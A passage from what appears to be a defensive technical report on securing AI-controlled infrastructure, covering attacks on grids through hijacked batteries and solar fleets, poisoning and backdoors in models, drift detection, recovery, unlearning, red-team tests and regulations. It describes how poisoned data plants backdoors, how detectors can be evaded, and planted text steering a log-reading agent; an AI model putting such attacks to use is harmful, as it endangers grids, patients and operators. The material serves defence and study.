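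One of Huang and colleagues' own tests is less reassuring. The attacker raised demand and then cut it sharply, and the frequency settled at about 61.7 hertz. That is just below the 61.8 hertz at which generators disconnect immediately, but above the 61.6 hertz that they list as a limit for 30 seconds, so generators would have started to disconnect after half a minute if the frequency had stayed there. They also assume that all protective equipment works as intended, and they note that misconfigured equipment has contributed to real blackouts.

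*MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022) examined attacks in which the attacker chooses the location. It used a 39-node model of the New England grid and 150,000 hijacked devices of 3 kilowatts each, or 450 megawatts in total. The paper confirmed that attacks spread evenly over the grid usually fail. Attacks concentrated where voltage was closest to instability succeeded far more often, and in the paper's detailed example the grid collapsed in about ten seconds. Each node held only about 12 megawatts of hijacked devices, which suggests that the model grid was running close to its limits.

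Shekari and colleagues also propose a defence. Protective equipment normally spreads power cuts evenly, which doesn't help a region that is short of power. When they changed the equipment to cut demand first where the voltage was falling fastest, the attacks succeeded much less often. They say the new method needs more analysis of how it handles natural faults.

In *From Caveman to COBA*, Abukhousa, Raymaker and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who takes over the web portal for a fleet of rooftop solar panels. They used a synthetic model of the grid on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, with a peak demand of 1,100 megawatts. In one version the attacker sends the same command to every inverter, and in another the attacker knows the grid and sends each location a different command to overload a chosen power line.

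The informed attacker overloaded one line when solar capacity reached about 30 per cent of local demand at the 20 chosen locations, or roughly 300 megawatts. The uniform commands overloaded it only when capacity was close to 100 per cent. A second line never reached its limit under any uniform command, but the informed attacker overloaded it at about 55 per cent. Voltages were still normal when the first overload appeared, so a voltage alarm would not have detected it.

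Abukhousa and colleagues describe their attacker, who has complete information and controls the whole fleet, as an upper bound. They left out protective equipment, grid staff's responses, and the sharing of the imbalance among generators. At 30 per cent, the line carried 100.1 per cent of its rated load. That would probably not trip it, since Huang and colleagues set their overload protection at twice the rating. The Abukhousa study is therefore better evidence about which lines need watching than about when they would fail.

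### How much 500 megawatts matters

The same fleet of batteries is a much greater threat to a small grid than to a large one. On the simulated Oahu grid, 500 megawatts is 45 per cent of peak demand. On the grid that Huang and colleagues studied, it is about 0.6 per cent, a smaller share than in the attack that had no serious effect.

Myrén, Afzal and Asplund (2025), in *The Dark Side of Flexibility*, scaled attacks on a nine-bus model to match the Swedish grid and compared the results with real incidents. They derived the formula *Y* = 49.92 − 0.06*X*, where *Y* is the lowest frequency in hertz after a sudden rise in demand and *X* is the rise as a percentage of average generation. For a rise of 500 megawatts, or about 2.8 per cent, the formula gives 49.75 hertz. That is below the normal range of 49.9 to 50.1, but well above the 49.5 at which they expect operators to start disconnecting customers.

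They also simulated hijacked large batteries suddenly supplying 1,000 megawatts. The frequency rose to 50.4 hertz without reserves and stayed in the normal range with them. This result assumes that all 782 megawatts of the relevant reserves respond instantly, but they actually take seconds. Attacks that alternated between raising and lowering demand caused swings more than twice as large as attacks in one direction. A rate limit in each device is particularly useful against alternating attacks because it prevents the attacker from quickly reversing the devices' demand.

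Myrén and colleagues consider it feasible to reproduce Sweden's worst recent grid disturbances by hijacking flexible devices. The smallest of these disturbances was a loss of 1,400 megawatts, which the grid survived. To match it, an attacker would need about 80 per cent of the 1,747 megawatts of flexible capacity the researchers estimate for 2025, but less than a fifth of the 8,000 megawatts in a forecast they cite for 2030.

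Across Europe, the limit on each device matters more than the limit on each company, because some companies have very large fleets. *Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability*, which the engineering firm DNV wrote for the trade association SolarPower Europe, found that more than a dozen manufacturers each control well over 3 gigawatts of solar capacity, and that a targeted compromise of 3 gigawatts could have serious consequences for the European grid (reported by Euronews, 2025). The association wants to restrict remote control of such fleets to the EU and places with equivalent security. It had already called for a separate security layer to monitor the commands that companies send to their devices (pv magazine, *SolarPower Europe calls for stronger cybersecurity measures*, 2024). Such a layer could block a command to a whole fleet even if the manufacturer's back end had approved it.

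### What the limits cost

Rate limits slow down useful equipment. With a limit of 1 per cent a minute, California's batteries would have had to start at about 5:20 p.m. to reach full power at 7 p.m. Sweden's fastest reserves must respond in 0.7 to 1.3 seconds, which a battery with this limit couldn't do on command. Manufacturers can avoid some of this delay by applying the limit only to outside commands and letting a battery respond quickly to the grid frequency it measures itself, which a remote attacker can't easily falsify.

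Human approval takes staff time. If the pump's model proposes a new speed every five minutes and each approval takes two minutes, an operator spends 9.6 hours a day on one pump. The operator would soon approve requests without reading them. The agencies warn that false alarms also distract operators and can lead to further mistakes or unnecessary shutdowns. Asking for approval only for speeds above 70 per cent keeps the number of requests manageable, but lets an attacker set any speed below that level without an operator seeing it.

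Manual fallback works only if someone still knows how to run the pump by hand. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that staff who rely on AI may lose this skill. A utility can maintain it by running the plant manually on a few planned days each year, though electricity costs will be higher on those days.

### When no one can approve each action

The agencies wrote their principles for industrial plants and utilities, and give no specific advice on cars or insulin pumps. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 28 metres a second, so if a driver took two seconds to approve an emergency stop, the car would travel 56 metres before the driver approved it. The car therefore has to act on its own, within limits that a separate computer enforces. That computer can block a sharp turn at high speed, because no normal journey requires one.

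Braking is harder to limit because a car must be able to brake fully when a child runs into the road, but an attacker can trigger the same response dangerously by making the car detect a false obstacle. The computer can require a second type of sensor to confirm the obstacle, but waiting for confirmation lengthens the stopping distance when the obstacle is real. A safe fallback is also less obvious than for a water pump, since a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a crash. The car needs enough working sensors and steering to reach the side of the road.

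An insulin pump also has to act on its own, often while the patient is asleep. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patient's preset supply is 1 unit an hour and the pump allows at most 3 units an hour. If false high glucose readings last three hours, the patient could get 6 extra units. If each unit lowers blood glucose by 2 millimoles per litre, the total fall is 12 millimoles per litre, about twice a normal glucose level, which could kill the patient. The pump therefore needs a limit on the total over several hours as well as on each dose.

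A cap of 1.5 extra units of insulin in any three hours limits the fall in glucose to 3 millimoles per litre. A patient who started at a normal 6 could still drop to 3 and need sugar quickly. A lower cap would be safer during an attack, but it would normally leave the patient's glucose too high for longer after a large meal. Stopping insulin altogether is also dangerous, because someone with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours. When the sensor's readings are unreliable, the pump should return to its preset supply and wake the patient.

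## Detecting an attack and recovering from it

When an insulin pump returns to its preset delivery rate, the patient is safe for the moment, but the manufacturer still doesn't know whether the sensor failed, the patient's body changed or someone falsified the readings. Staff can determine the cause only from records that the pump and the back end made before anyone noticed a problem. The same records help them decide which devices, data and models they can still trust.

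### What to record

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises operators to define these records in advance. Its list covers the condition of each device, firmware and model hashes, attestation results, sensor health and inference statistics. It also asks for tamper-resistant logs of what the AI did and when people intervened. For a manufacturer of home batteries, the records might be:

| Record | Example | What staff can learn from it |
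|---|---|---|
| Firmware and model hashes | The hash of each file, at every start and update | Which batteries ran an altered or outdated file, and since when |
| Attestation results | Each pass or failure, with the time | When a battery last started approved software |
| Sensor health | Error codes, recalibrations and missing readings | Whether a sensor was already failing |
| Input statistics | Hourly lowest, highest and average temperature | Whether the data changed |
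| Output statistics | Hourly number of predictions, their average and the model's confidence | Whether the model's behaviour changed while its inputs stayed the same |
| Model decisions | Each charging command, with the model's version | Which commands came from the model |
| Human overrides | Who blocked or changed a command, and why | Whether an employee, or a thief with the employee's account, intervened |

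CISA and ASD's ACSC add that the AI should appear in the logs under its own identity, separate from those of employees and ordinary programs. Otherwise investigators can't tell whether the model, a script or a person set the charging power.

An attacker who takes over a battery will want to remove the evidence. To make this harder, the security chip can sign each record, and each record can contain a serial number and the hash of the record before it. If someone deletes or changes a record, the later hashes no longer match. An attacker who controls the battery could have the chip sign a false series, but the server already holds the earlier records. If the battery uploads every hour, the attacker can rewrite at most an hour of records.

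Connections also fail, and attackers sometimes cut them, so the battery should store records and send them when the connection returns. One 200-byte record every five minutes takes up about 58 kilobytes a day, so a month's records fit in less than 2 megabytes. A patient attacker could trigger thousands of trivial events to push older records out of a full memory. The manufacturer can prevent this by reserving separate space for hashes, attestation failures and overrides. The server should also log when each record arrives, because the battery's clock may be wrong, and raise an alarm if a battery sends nothing for an unusually long time.

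All this recording can expose private information. Hourly charging figures can show when a family is asleep or on holiday, and a pump's inputs are medical data. Hashes and attestation results reveal little about the owner, so the manufacturer can keep them for years. It could keep hourly summaries for a year and leave raw readings on the battery for two weeks, uploading them only after an alarm. But a summary doesn't show which readings someone falsified, and if an attack goes unnoticed for three months, the raw readings from its beginning are gone.

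### Telling an attack from a fault or from drift

Drift is a change over time that makes a model less accurate. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which familiar situations become more or less common, from concept drift, in which the same data comes to mean something different. For example, data drift occurs when a battery manufacturer starts selling more batteries in cold places. If the manufacturer introduces a new type of battery for which low voltage is normal, a model that treats low voltage as a sign of wear suffers concept drift. Concept drift is harder to notice because the inputs may look the same.

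The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) suggests as a rule of thumb that gradual change is more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. The rule helps with crude attacks, but the agency's own list of causes of drift includes a data field that switches from miles to kilometres, an abrupt change that isn't an attack. An attacker can also move slowly, for instance by poisoning each monthly release a little. Staff therefore have to look at several signs together to tell drift from an attack.

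| Sign | Sensor fault | Ordinary drift | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices affected | One, or one production batch | Many, in a pattern that fits weather, age or use | Often those that share a password, supplier or server |
| Timing | Sudden failure or steady decline | Usually slow | Sudden, or slow if the attacker is patient |
| Hashes, logins and attestation | Normal | Normal | Sometimes abnormal |
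| A separate instrument | Disagrees with the reading | Agrees with it | Disagrees, if the attacker changed the reading |
| Who gains from the errors | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | Often someone |

Every row of the table has exceptions. The recalled glucose sensors described earlier came from one faulty production line, so they all erred in the same direction, as they might in an attack. A driver who tampers with a charging sensor leaves the same records as a broken sensor. A bad update from the manufacturer can change every battery within hours, much as a thief with the signing key could.

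Automatic drift detectors don't reliably show whether a system is under attack. Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Online AutoML*, trained five kinds of model on a stream of network traffic from connected devices and put false labels into the training data. They ran a detector called EDDM, which raises an alarm when a model's mistakes come closer together. With a simple decision-tree model, it raised 13 alarms on clean data, 13 when 40 per cent of the labels were false, and 10 when all of them were. With another model, it raised none on clean data and 15 with 40 per cent false labels.

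Nwokoye and colleagues also found that hardly any alarms coincided with altered samples. But there was no overlap even when every training label was false, which suggests this comparison wasn't meaningful. The alarm counts are better evidence, though they come from a single dataset. Attackers can also target the detector. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that attacks on a malware classifier work differently against the drift detector beside it, so operators should test the two together.

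Some slow changes escape detection. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, trained models to predict the next readings of four simulated walking robots, then gradually falsified the robots' speed readings. Three types of detector almost never raised an alarm below a certain rate of change, and almost always did above it. When the error added to the readings swung evenly above and below zero, all three missed it at every strength tested.

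One robot, which hops on a single leg, often fell before any detector raised an alarm. At one strength of falsification, it fell an average of 25 time steps after the falsification began, while the detectors needed about 50 time steps of data. The robot is an extreme case, since it also fell in about half the runs with almost no falsification. The result is still a reason to give fragile equipment fixed limits that don't depend on an alarm.

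*Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (Xue, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to distinguish faults from attacks on the link between a controller and its equipment. A detector at the controller uses the commands to predict what the sensors should report. A second detector, at the equipment, uses the readings to predict which command the controller should send.

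Xue and colleagues' method uses two detectors, one for the controller and one for the pump, to distinguish faults from attacks. If the pump wears out, its readings no longer fit the commands, so the controller's detector raises an alarm. The pump's detector stays silent because the commands still follow from the readings. If an attacker speeds up the pump and replays old, normal readings to the controller, the pump's detector raises an alarm and the controller's stays silent. Xue and colleagues tested the method only in simulation, on a linear system. It would probably mistake tampering with the sensor itself for a fault, because both detectors would receive the same false reading.

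Staff can also give the device a few stored inputs with known answers. If the device's answers differ from the known ones, something has altered the model or its software. If they match, the cause is probably in the readings, although a model with a backdoor would also pass this test.

Staff should stop the model from learning until they know what caused the problem. Retraining on recent data is the usual fix for drift, but after a poisoning attack it would train the model on more of the attacker's data. Pausing for a few days usually does much less harm.

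### How many alarms are real

In a large fleet, as with the patient monitor described earlier, most alarms are false when attacks are rare. If *p* is the share of devices that an attacker has compromised, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of healthy devices that it wrongly flags, then:

share of alarms that are real = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose 10 of the manufacturer's 100,000 batteries are compromised, and the detector catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others. On average, it raises 9.5 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are real. About 105 batteries would have to be compromised for half of the alarms to be real.

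The manufacturer could change this greatly with a second check that compares the energy each flagged battery reports with the home's electricity meter readings. Suppose this check catches 90 per cent of compromised batteries and wrongly flags 1 per cent of healthy ones.

| Stage | Compromised batteries | Healthy batteries | Compromised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole fleet | 10 | 99,990 | 0.01 per cent |
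| Flagged by the detector | 9.5 | 100 | 9 per cent |
| Also flagged by an independent check | 8.6 | 1 | 90 per cent |
| Also flagged by a check that shares half the detector's false alarms | 8.6 | 50 | 14 per cent |

The meter comparison is a worse test than the detector and would wrongly flag about 1,000 batteries on its own, but it helps because it makes different mistakes. The last row shows what happens if cold weather causes half of the detector's false alarms and also misleads the meter comparison. Repeating the same test the next day has a similar weakness, because a healthy battery in a cold garage will probably fail it again. Requiring both checks to agree also misses more attacks, on average 1.4 of the 10 compromised batteries instead of 0.5.

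The manufacturer can also look for clusters of alarms. If each installer set up 50 batteries, the fleet has 2,000 such groups, and each should average 0.05 false alarms a day. Three or more alarms from one group in a day would occur by chance somewhere in the fleet only about once in 25 days, so they deserve a quick look. The cause might still be a shared fault rather than an attack.

If the detector runs daily and raises 100 false alarms each time, investigating them at 15 minutes each takes 25 hours of staff time a day. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large operations centre where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack. The Canadian Centre advises operators to act immediately on serious events, such as a failed integrity check, and to review weaker anomalies later.

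### The order of recovery

Once staff confirm an attack, they should first bring the equipment to a safe state while they can still reach it. Home batteries, for example, could switch to a simple charging schedule that doesn't use AI. The fleet should make this switch gradually to avoid disturbing the grid.

Next, staff isolate the affected devices from the fleet's servers and from each other. Each device should keep one narrow connection to a separate recovery server so that technicians don't have to visit every home. Before restarting a device, staff should copy its logs and, if possible, its memory, because a restart can erase traces of the attack. The Canadian Centre wants automatic isolation and fail-safe modes to work on the device even without cloud security services. This is particularly important if the attacker controls the back end.

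Staff then revoke credentials, first for administrators' accounts and then for programs and devices. Otherwise, an attacker with an administrator's account could issue new device credentials. Staff should work from a computer that the attacker couldn't have reached. They isolate devices before revoking credentials because an attacker who notices credentials failing may use any remaining access to do as much damage as possible.

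After that, staff stop all learning, including scheduled training jobs, federated rounds and automatic releases. A separate team can do this sooner, since stopping learning doesn't affect the running equipment. The Australian Cyber Security Centre similarly advises developers to abort training if the database fails its certificate check, and to audit the data before continuing. The legal time limits for reporting the incident may already have started, as the next section explains.

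The fleet can now return to an earlier model that staff trust, but they need to restore more than its weights. A model trained on miles will fail if the program that prepares its inputs now supplies kilometres. Each saved version should include the firmware, settings, alarm limits and data-preparation code that worked with the model. Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy, writing in POWER magazine, advises infrastructure operators to save such known-safe states routinely. CISA and ASD's ACSC also ask operators to include AI failures in their incident plans, with instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI.

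### Choosing a model when nobody knows when the attack began

A model that the manufacturer released before anyone discovered the break-in may already be poisoned. Staff need to compare the date the model's training data ended with the earliest date false data could have entered. For example, they might discover false readings in September and trace the first suspicious login to June. If the access logs go back only to May, they can't rule out a break-in before May.

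Late labels make the date harder to establish. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which uses fraud detection as an example, points out that poisoned data can enter retraining before anyone detects it. A label such as "failed within six months" arrives half a year after the readings, and a manufacturer that retrains monthly could release about six models in that time.

If staff know how the poisoned model misbehaves, they can test older versions for the same fault. With 24 monthly versions, they can test one near the middle, discard the half that can't contain the first bad version, and repeat. This takes at most five tests. The search works only if the fault remained in every later version, which is likely but not certain with incremental training.

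Otherwise they have to weigh the risk that an old model is already poisoned against the harm of using outdated software. In the following invented example, each month of a model's age counts as one unit of harm from lost accuracy. Using a poisoned model counts as 100 units where it could injure someone, and 10 where it only causes inconvenience.

| Model | Age in September | Chance that it is poisoned | Expected cost, danger to people | Expected cost, inconvenience |
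|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 8 months | 2 per cent | 10 | 8.2 |
| April | 5 months | 10 per cent | 15 | 6 |
| June | 3 months | 40 per cent | 43 | 7 |
| August | 1 month | 90 per cent | 91 | 10 |

The best choice is the January model if people could get hurt and the April model otherwise. If dangerous equipment can run without any model at a loss of less than 10 units, its operator should run it that way until the model has been retrained. The percentages are guesses, so staff should vary them and check whether their choice changes.

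The manufacturer should keep old versions where an attacker can't alter them, check the chosen one against the hash in its approval record, and sign it again under a higher version number.

### Removing the influence of bad data

While the equipment runs on the older model, staff can look for the affected data. Provenance records let them list every example from the compromised devices, accounts and dates. Staff also have to find anything derived from those examples, such as synthetic data from a generator trained on them, and other models that used the same data store. Federated learning leaves no readings to search, so the manufacturer has to go back to a shared model from before the compromised devices took part and repeat the later rounds without them.

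The standard repair is to retrain from scratch without the bad data. For a sensor model with a few thousand weights, this may take only minutes. Retraining a large vision model can be very expensive, so researchers have developed machine unlearning, which adjusts an existing model to remove the influence of chosen data.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on models that classified images or film reviews. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10 per cent of the original training computation. None of the methods consistently matched retraining.

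The results depended on the attack. In one test, 750 poisoned images cut an image model's accuracy to 81.7 per cent. Further training on the clean images raised it to 87.7 per cent, close to the 89.2 per cent from retraining. But this usually failed to remove attacks that made the model misjudge chosen images. Based on tests on simpler models, Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples move the weights further than ordinary ones do, and in directions that clean data hardly affects. If so, further training on clean data would leave much of the change in place.

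Investigators are unlikely to have a complete list of the manipulated examples, and retraining without the ones they find can still fail. In the experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, attackers manipulated 1 per cent of the training data. Retraining without 80 per cent of the manipulated examples didn't remove the harm, because the other 20 per cent remained in the data. If an attacker had planted 1,000 examples and staff found 800, the remaining 200 might be enough to restore a backdoor.

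According to *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025), this is most likely when every poisoned image contains the same trigger, because a model can learn the trigger from the few images that staff missed. Random wrong labels have no common pattern, so those that remain do little harm beyond their own examples.

Their method, REM, adds spare neurons to the poisoned model. It removes the effect of the known bad examples from the original neurons, which also lowers the model's ordinary accuracy. It then restores that accuracy by training on all the data, while steering whatever resembles the known bad examples into the spare neurons. Finally, it deletes the spare neurons, which removes most of the undiscovered poison's effect.

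Schoepf and colleagues tested REM on an image model with 1,000 corrupted training images. They used three kinds of corruption and varied the share of corrupted images identified from 10 to 100 per cent. The table shows the averages.

| Repair | Correct on the corrupted images | Correct on ordinary test images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 per cent | 89.9 per cent |
| Retraining without the identified images | 53.6 per cent | 90.5 per cent |
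| REM | 81.2 per cent | 90.5 per cent |

REM did much better than retraining when staff had found only some of the bad images, but the repaired model still got nearly a fifth of the corrupted images wrong. The tests used small pictures, so a manufacturer would have to repeat them on its own telemetry. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark of unlearning methods, found that their success against poisoning varies greatly with the type of attack.

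A company that deleted its detailed readings to protect privacy may have nothing left to retrain on. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) proposes a repair for this case. Staff collect a small set of examples with a similar kind of corruption and briefly train the poisoned model on them, which makes the fault worse. They measure how the weights changed and subtract a multiple of that change from the poisoned model. If staff haven't identified the trigger, they can't use this method because they don't know what kind of corruption to imitate.

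Attackers can also exploit unlearning. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes attacks in which removing chosen data activates hidden behaviour in the model. A company should therefore test the model after any large batch of deletion requests, particularly if the requests come from related accounts.

Developers can reduce the retraining needed after an attack by dividing the training data into, for example, ten parts, training a model on each and averaging the models' predictions. If all the data from an installer's batteries goes into the same part, false data from that installer affects only one model, and the company retrains only that one. Because each model learns from less data, the combined predictions may be somewhat less accurate. If the data wasn't divided this way, current evidence supports using unlearning only as a stopgap while the company retrains, and testing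 the result for the original fault.

The retrained model then goes out in stages, like any other release. Before a compromised battery rejoins the fleet, the manufacturer reinstalls its approved software, checks its attestation and issues a new key. The manufacturer should also keep that battery's readings out of training until a technician has checked the sensors, because new software can't repair a sensor that someone has tampered with.

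## Testing the system and meeting legal requirements

A home battery that rejoins the fleet after an attack has fresh software and a new key, but only the manufacturer has vouched for it. A regulator, an insurer or a large customer may want an independent assessor to judge whether the system's protections work. The assessor can't test everything, so it makes sense to restate each protection as a claim that a test could disprove.

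A security requirement needs to be specific enough to fail a test. For example, a tester can check "The server rejects a reading if the car named in it doesn't match the car's key" with one genuine car and one false message, while "Our telemetry is secure" is too vague to test. In its February 2026 guidance on medical devices, the FDA similarly asks manufacturers to show that they implemented each security requirement and to justify their assumptions about where the boundaries lie.

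| Trust boundary | Claim | Test that could disprove it | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical world to sensor | False readings can't push equipment outside safe limits | Feed the sensor plausible false values, first quickly and then slowly | Recordings of the readings, the model's output and the equipment; time to the first alarm |
| Device to telemetry server | The server accepts readings only from the device they name | Send a reading in another device's name; connect with a revoked key | Server logs of the rejections; dated revocation list |
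| Data store to training job | No owner can exceed the cap, and nobody can change approved data | Submit too many examples from one test account; alter one approved example | Provenance records; hash of the training data |
| Device to federated server | A few devices can't move the shared model beyond a stated amount | Send one oversized update, then several small ones that agree | The clipping limit; the model's change with and without the false updates |
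| Model repository to device | Devices load only approved, current models | Offer an altered model, an old one and one for different hardware | Device logs; list of people who can approve a signature |
| Outsiders' text to log-reading agent | Planted text can't cause a harmful repair | Put false diagnoses in every field a visitor can fill | The agent's permissions; full records of each run |
| Model to equipment | Equipment stays within its limits whatever the model requests | Replace the model with a program that sends the worst possible commands | Recordings from the controller and the independent safety controller |
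| Staff and contractors to back end | One stolen account can't command the fleet | Give the tester an ordinary employee's login | Table of account rights; log of the tester's attempts |
| Back end to cloud provider | The provider's staff can't read data during processing | Try to read the memory as an administrator; present false attestation evidence | Attestation rules; list of accepted servers |

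The assessor should choose the devices to inspect, because a manufacturer may pick its best-maintained ones. If one battery in 20 has a security setting switched off, a random sample of 10 has a 40 per cent chance of including at least one such battery, and a sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance. The assessor should also compare the hashes of the tested software with those of the software running in the field.

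### Penetration tests

In a penetration test, the owner pays people to break into the system and report how far they got. The FDA wants the report to cover the testers' independence and expertise, the scope and duration of the test, the methods and the findings. If an outside firm did the work, the manufacturer should submit that firm's original report.

The scope of a security test matters most. Curry found Subaru's customer app well protected but got in through an employee panel, which a test limited to the app would have missed. The owner should therefore include administration panels, contractors' systems and the update server in the test.

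Testers also need time to combine flaws. Kaspersky's auditors started at a contractor's wiki and reached a car's engine by combining several weaknesses, none of which would have been enough alone. The FDA's recommended tests include this kind of chaining, fuzz testing, which feeds a program malformed input until it fails, and searches for default or built-in passwords.

Developers often leave a rare bug unfixed because few users will encounter it. The FDA warns that this reasoning does not hold for security flaws, because an attacker who learns how to trigger the bug can do so continuously. Manufacturers that postpone a fix should explain why, give a date and state whether devices already sold will receive it.

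The FDA suggests repeating the tests at regular intervals, such as every year. It also asks manufacturers to track the share of known vulnerabilities they have patched, how long each patch took to develop and how long it took to reach devices in use. Car makers could track the same figures, since Volkswagen's Bluetooth fix took more than two years to reach some cars.

### Red-team exercises with false data

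A red team testing the data checks can assume that an attacker has already broken in, rather than trying to break in as a penetration tester would, and measure how far false readings shift the model's output before anyone notices.

Suppose the delivery company gives its red team control of the readings from three test vans, on an isolated copy of the system, and asks it to get a healthy battery replaced under warranty. The team tries crude changes first, then slow ones, and then reads the code for the company's checks. If the checks allow an 8 per cent gap between the van's figure and the charger's meter, the team will under-report by 7 per cent. The company should record how far the estimated battery life moved before the first alarm, because a result of "attack detected" could mean that the alarm came after the battery had been replaced.

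Data from the exercise must never enter the real training store, or it will poison the model. CISA and ASD's ACSC also advise operators not to expose production data in test environments.

The red team can test the release checks by planting backdoors in copies of the training data. If reviewers receive 20 poisoned copies along with some clean ones and catch 15 of the poisoned ones, the detection rate is 75 per cent. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 91 per cent. The result applies only to backdoors like the planted ones, so the team should use varied types of backdoor.

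### Hardware-in-the-loop tests

Some faults appear only when software runs on the real controller, but testing for them on real equipment could burst a pipe. A hardware-in-the-loop test instead connects the real controller to a computer that simulates the equipment. For the water utility's pump, the computer calculates the tank level and pressure from the pump's speed and sends them to the controller as sensor signals.

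The tester replaces the model with a program that requests forbidden speeds and sudden changes, and checks that the controller enforces the utility's limits. The tester then raises the simulated pressure until the independent safety controller cuts the power, and then tests faults such as a frozen sensor, late messages or a power failure halfway through a speed change. A controller might, for example, lose its rate limit whenever it restarts. The FDA similarly asks makers of medical devices to consider attacks while a device is starting up, on standby or changing state.

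CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend starting with simple tests that developers can repeat quickly, then moving to realistic systems with hardware in the loop, and only then to the live plant. Virtual controllers can speed up testing when the physical effects don't matter. A simulator contains only the physics its developers included, so if they left out the pressure wave that follows a sudden stop, a dangerous command will pass the simulated tests. The first live tests should therefore use much narrower limits.

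### Drills for losing the cloud or the model

Drills test people as well as equipment. To practise for a cloud outage, the battery manufacturer can disconnect 100 volunteers' batteries from the cloud for a day, and larger groups later. Staff check that each battery switches to its simple schedule, keeps its records and uploads them once reconnected.

Reconnection needs a separate test. A server that can authenticate 200 batteries a second will take more than eight minutes to handle 100,000 that return together. Batteries that retry every few seconds in the meantime may overload it, so each should wait a random time before trying again.

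Hospitals face a similar problem with staff. The FDA asks manufacturers to analyse attacks that could harm several patients at once, and gives the example of bedside monitors that all restart together. Suppose a ward has 24 monitored patients and four nurses, and checking one patient by hand takes five minutes. Each round would then take half an hour, which may be too long for the sickest patients. The hospital could run a drill to find out how many extra staff it has to call.

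In a drill for losing the model, a manager announces without warning that the current version is compromised. Staff have to return the fleet to an approved version or a schedule without AI, and prove which version each device is running. The manager records how long this took and how many devices staff could not reach.

### What a passed test leaves open

No practical number of tests can rule out an unknown backdoor. Suppose a backdoor responds only when five readings each fall in a particular tenth of their range. If the readings are independent and spread evenly across their ranges, one random input in 100,000 triggers it on average, and 100,000 random tests have a 63 per cent chance of triggering it at least once. If the trigger uses eight readings, the same number of tests has a 0.1 per cent chance. When a test does trigger the backdoor, the tester must still recognise that the output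 is wrong.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor that no tester with realistic computing power can find by querying the classifier. The attacker in their proof controls the training, so the result applies more to suppliers than to drivers who send false readings. A company that buys a model therefore has to rely partly on knowing who trained it and how.

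Resisting a fixed list of attacks is also weak evidence that a system can resist an attacker who adapts, as the conflicting results for log-reading agents suggest. The assessor should ask whether the testers knew how the defence worked and how many attempts they made. Readers can weigh a finding such as "Three people with full knowledge of the detector failed to evade it in four weeks", but the test can't support a claim as broad as "resistant to false data".

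Test results also become outdated as the model changes. If a manufacturer retrains its model monthly but hires testers once a year, people test only one version in twelve. The manufacturer can run automated versions of the earlier attacks on every release and bring the testers back early when the model gains a new capability.

### Binding rules in December 2026

Six sets of rules cover much of the equipment discussed so far, and they bind different companies.

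| Rule | Who must comply | What they must show | Deadlines for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| US section 524B | Companies seeking FDA permission to sell a connected medical device | A plan for vulnerabilities, secure processes, patches and a list of software components | None in section 524B; other FDA rules allow 5 or 10 working days, or 30 calendar days |
| UN Regulation 155 | Vehicle makers seeking approval in the EU, Japan and other places that apply it | A certified security management system, plus a risk assessment and tests for each vehicle type | A report on monitoring and attacks at least once a year |
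| US connected-vehicle rule | Makers and importers of connected passenger vehicles, and importers of their connectivity hardware | No prohibited Chinese or Russian technology | None |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of most connected hardware and software sold in the EU | From 11 December 2027: a risk assessment, secure design and security updates | Since 11 September 2026: 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report |
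| EU NIS2 Directive | Mainly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | Measures to manage security risks, approved by senior management | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report within a month |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of high-risk AI, with lighter duties for organisations that use it | From December 2027 or August 2028: accuracy, robustness and security | Once these duties apply: generally 15 days, 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

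**Medical devices in the United States.** Section 524B, titled *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code, defines a "cyber device" as one that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA reads this broadly and includes devices with a USB port, even if the maker never meant them to go online. The security requirements also cover related systems, such as the maker's update servers. Makers must patch known unacceptable flaws on a regular cycle and critical ones as soon as possible.

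According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the law doesn't apply to submissions made before 29 March 2023. An older device is covered only if its maker changes it in a way that needs a new review. The penetration tests and drawings described in the FDA's guidance are recommendations, but a maker that leaves them out has to show reasonable assurance of security in another way.

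Incident reports depend on danger to patients. Device makers have 30 calendar days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again (eCFR, *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*). The limit is five working days if they must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health (reproduced in FindLaw's *Generally, what are the reporting requirements that apply to me?*). A maker that corrects or removes a device to reduce a health risk must generally tell the FDA within 10 working days (eCFR, *Reports of corrections and removals*). A theft of glucose records that endangers nobody's health triggers none of these deadlines, although privacy laws may set others.

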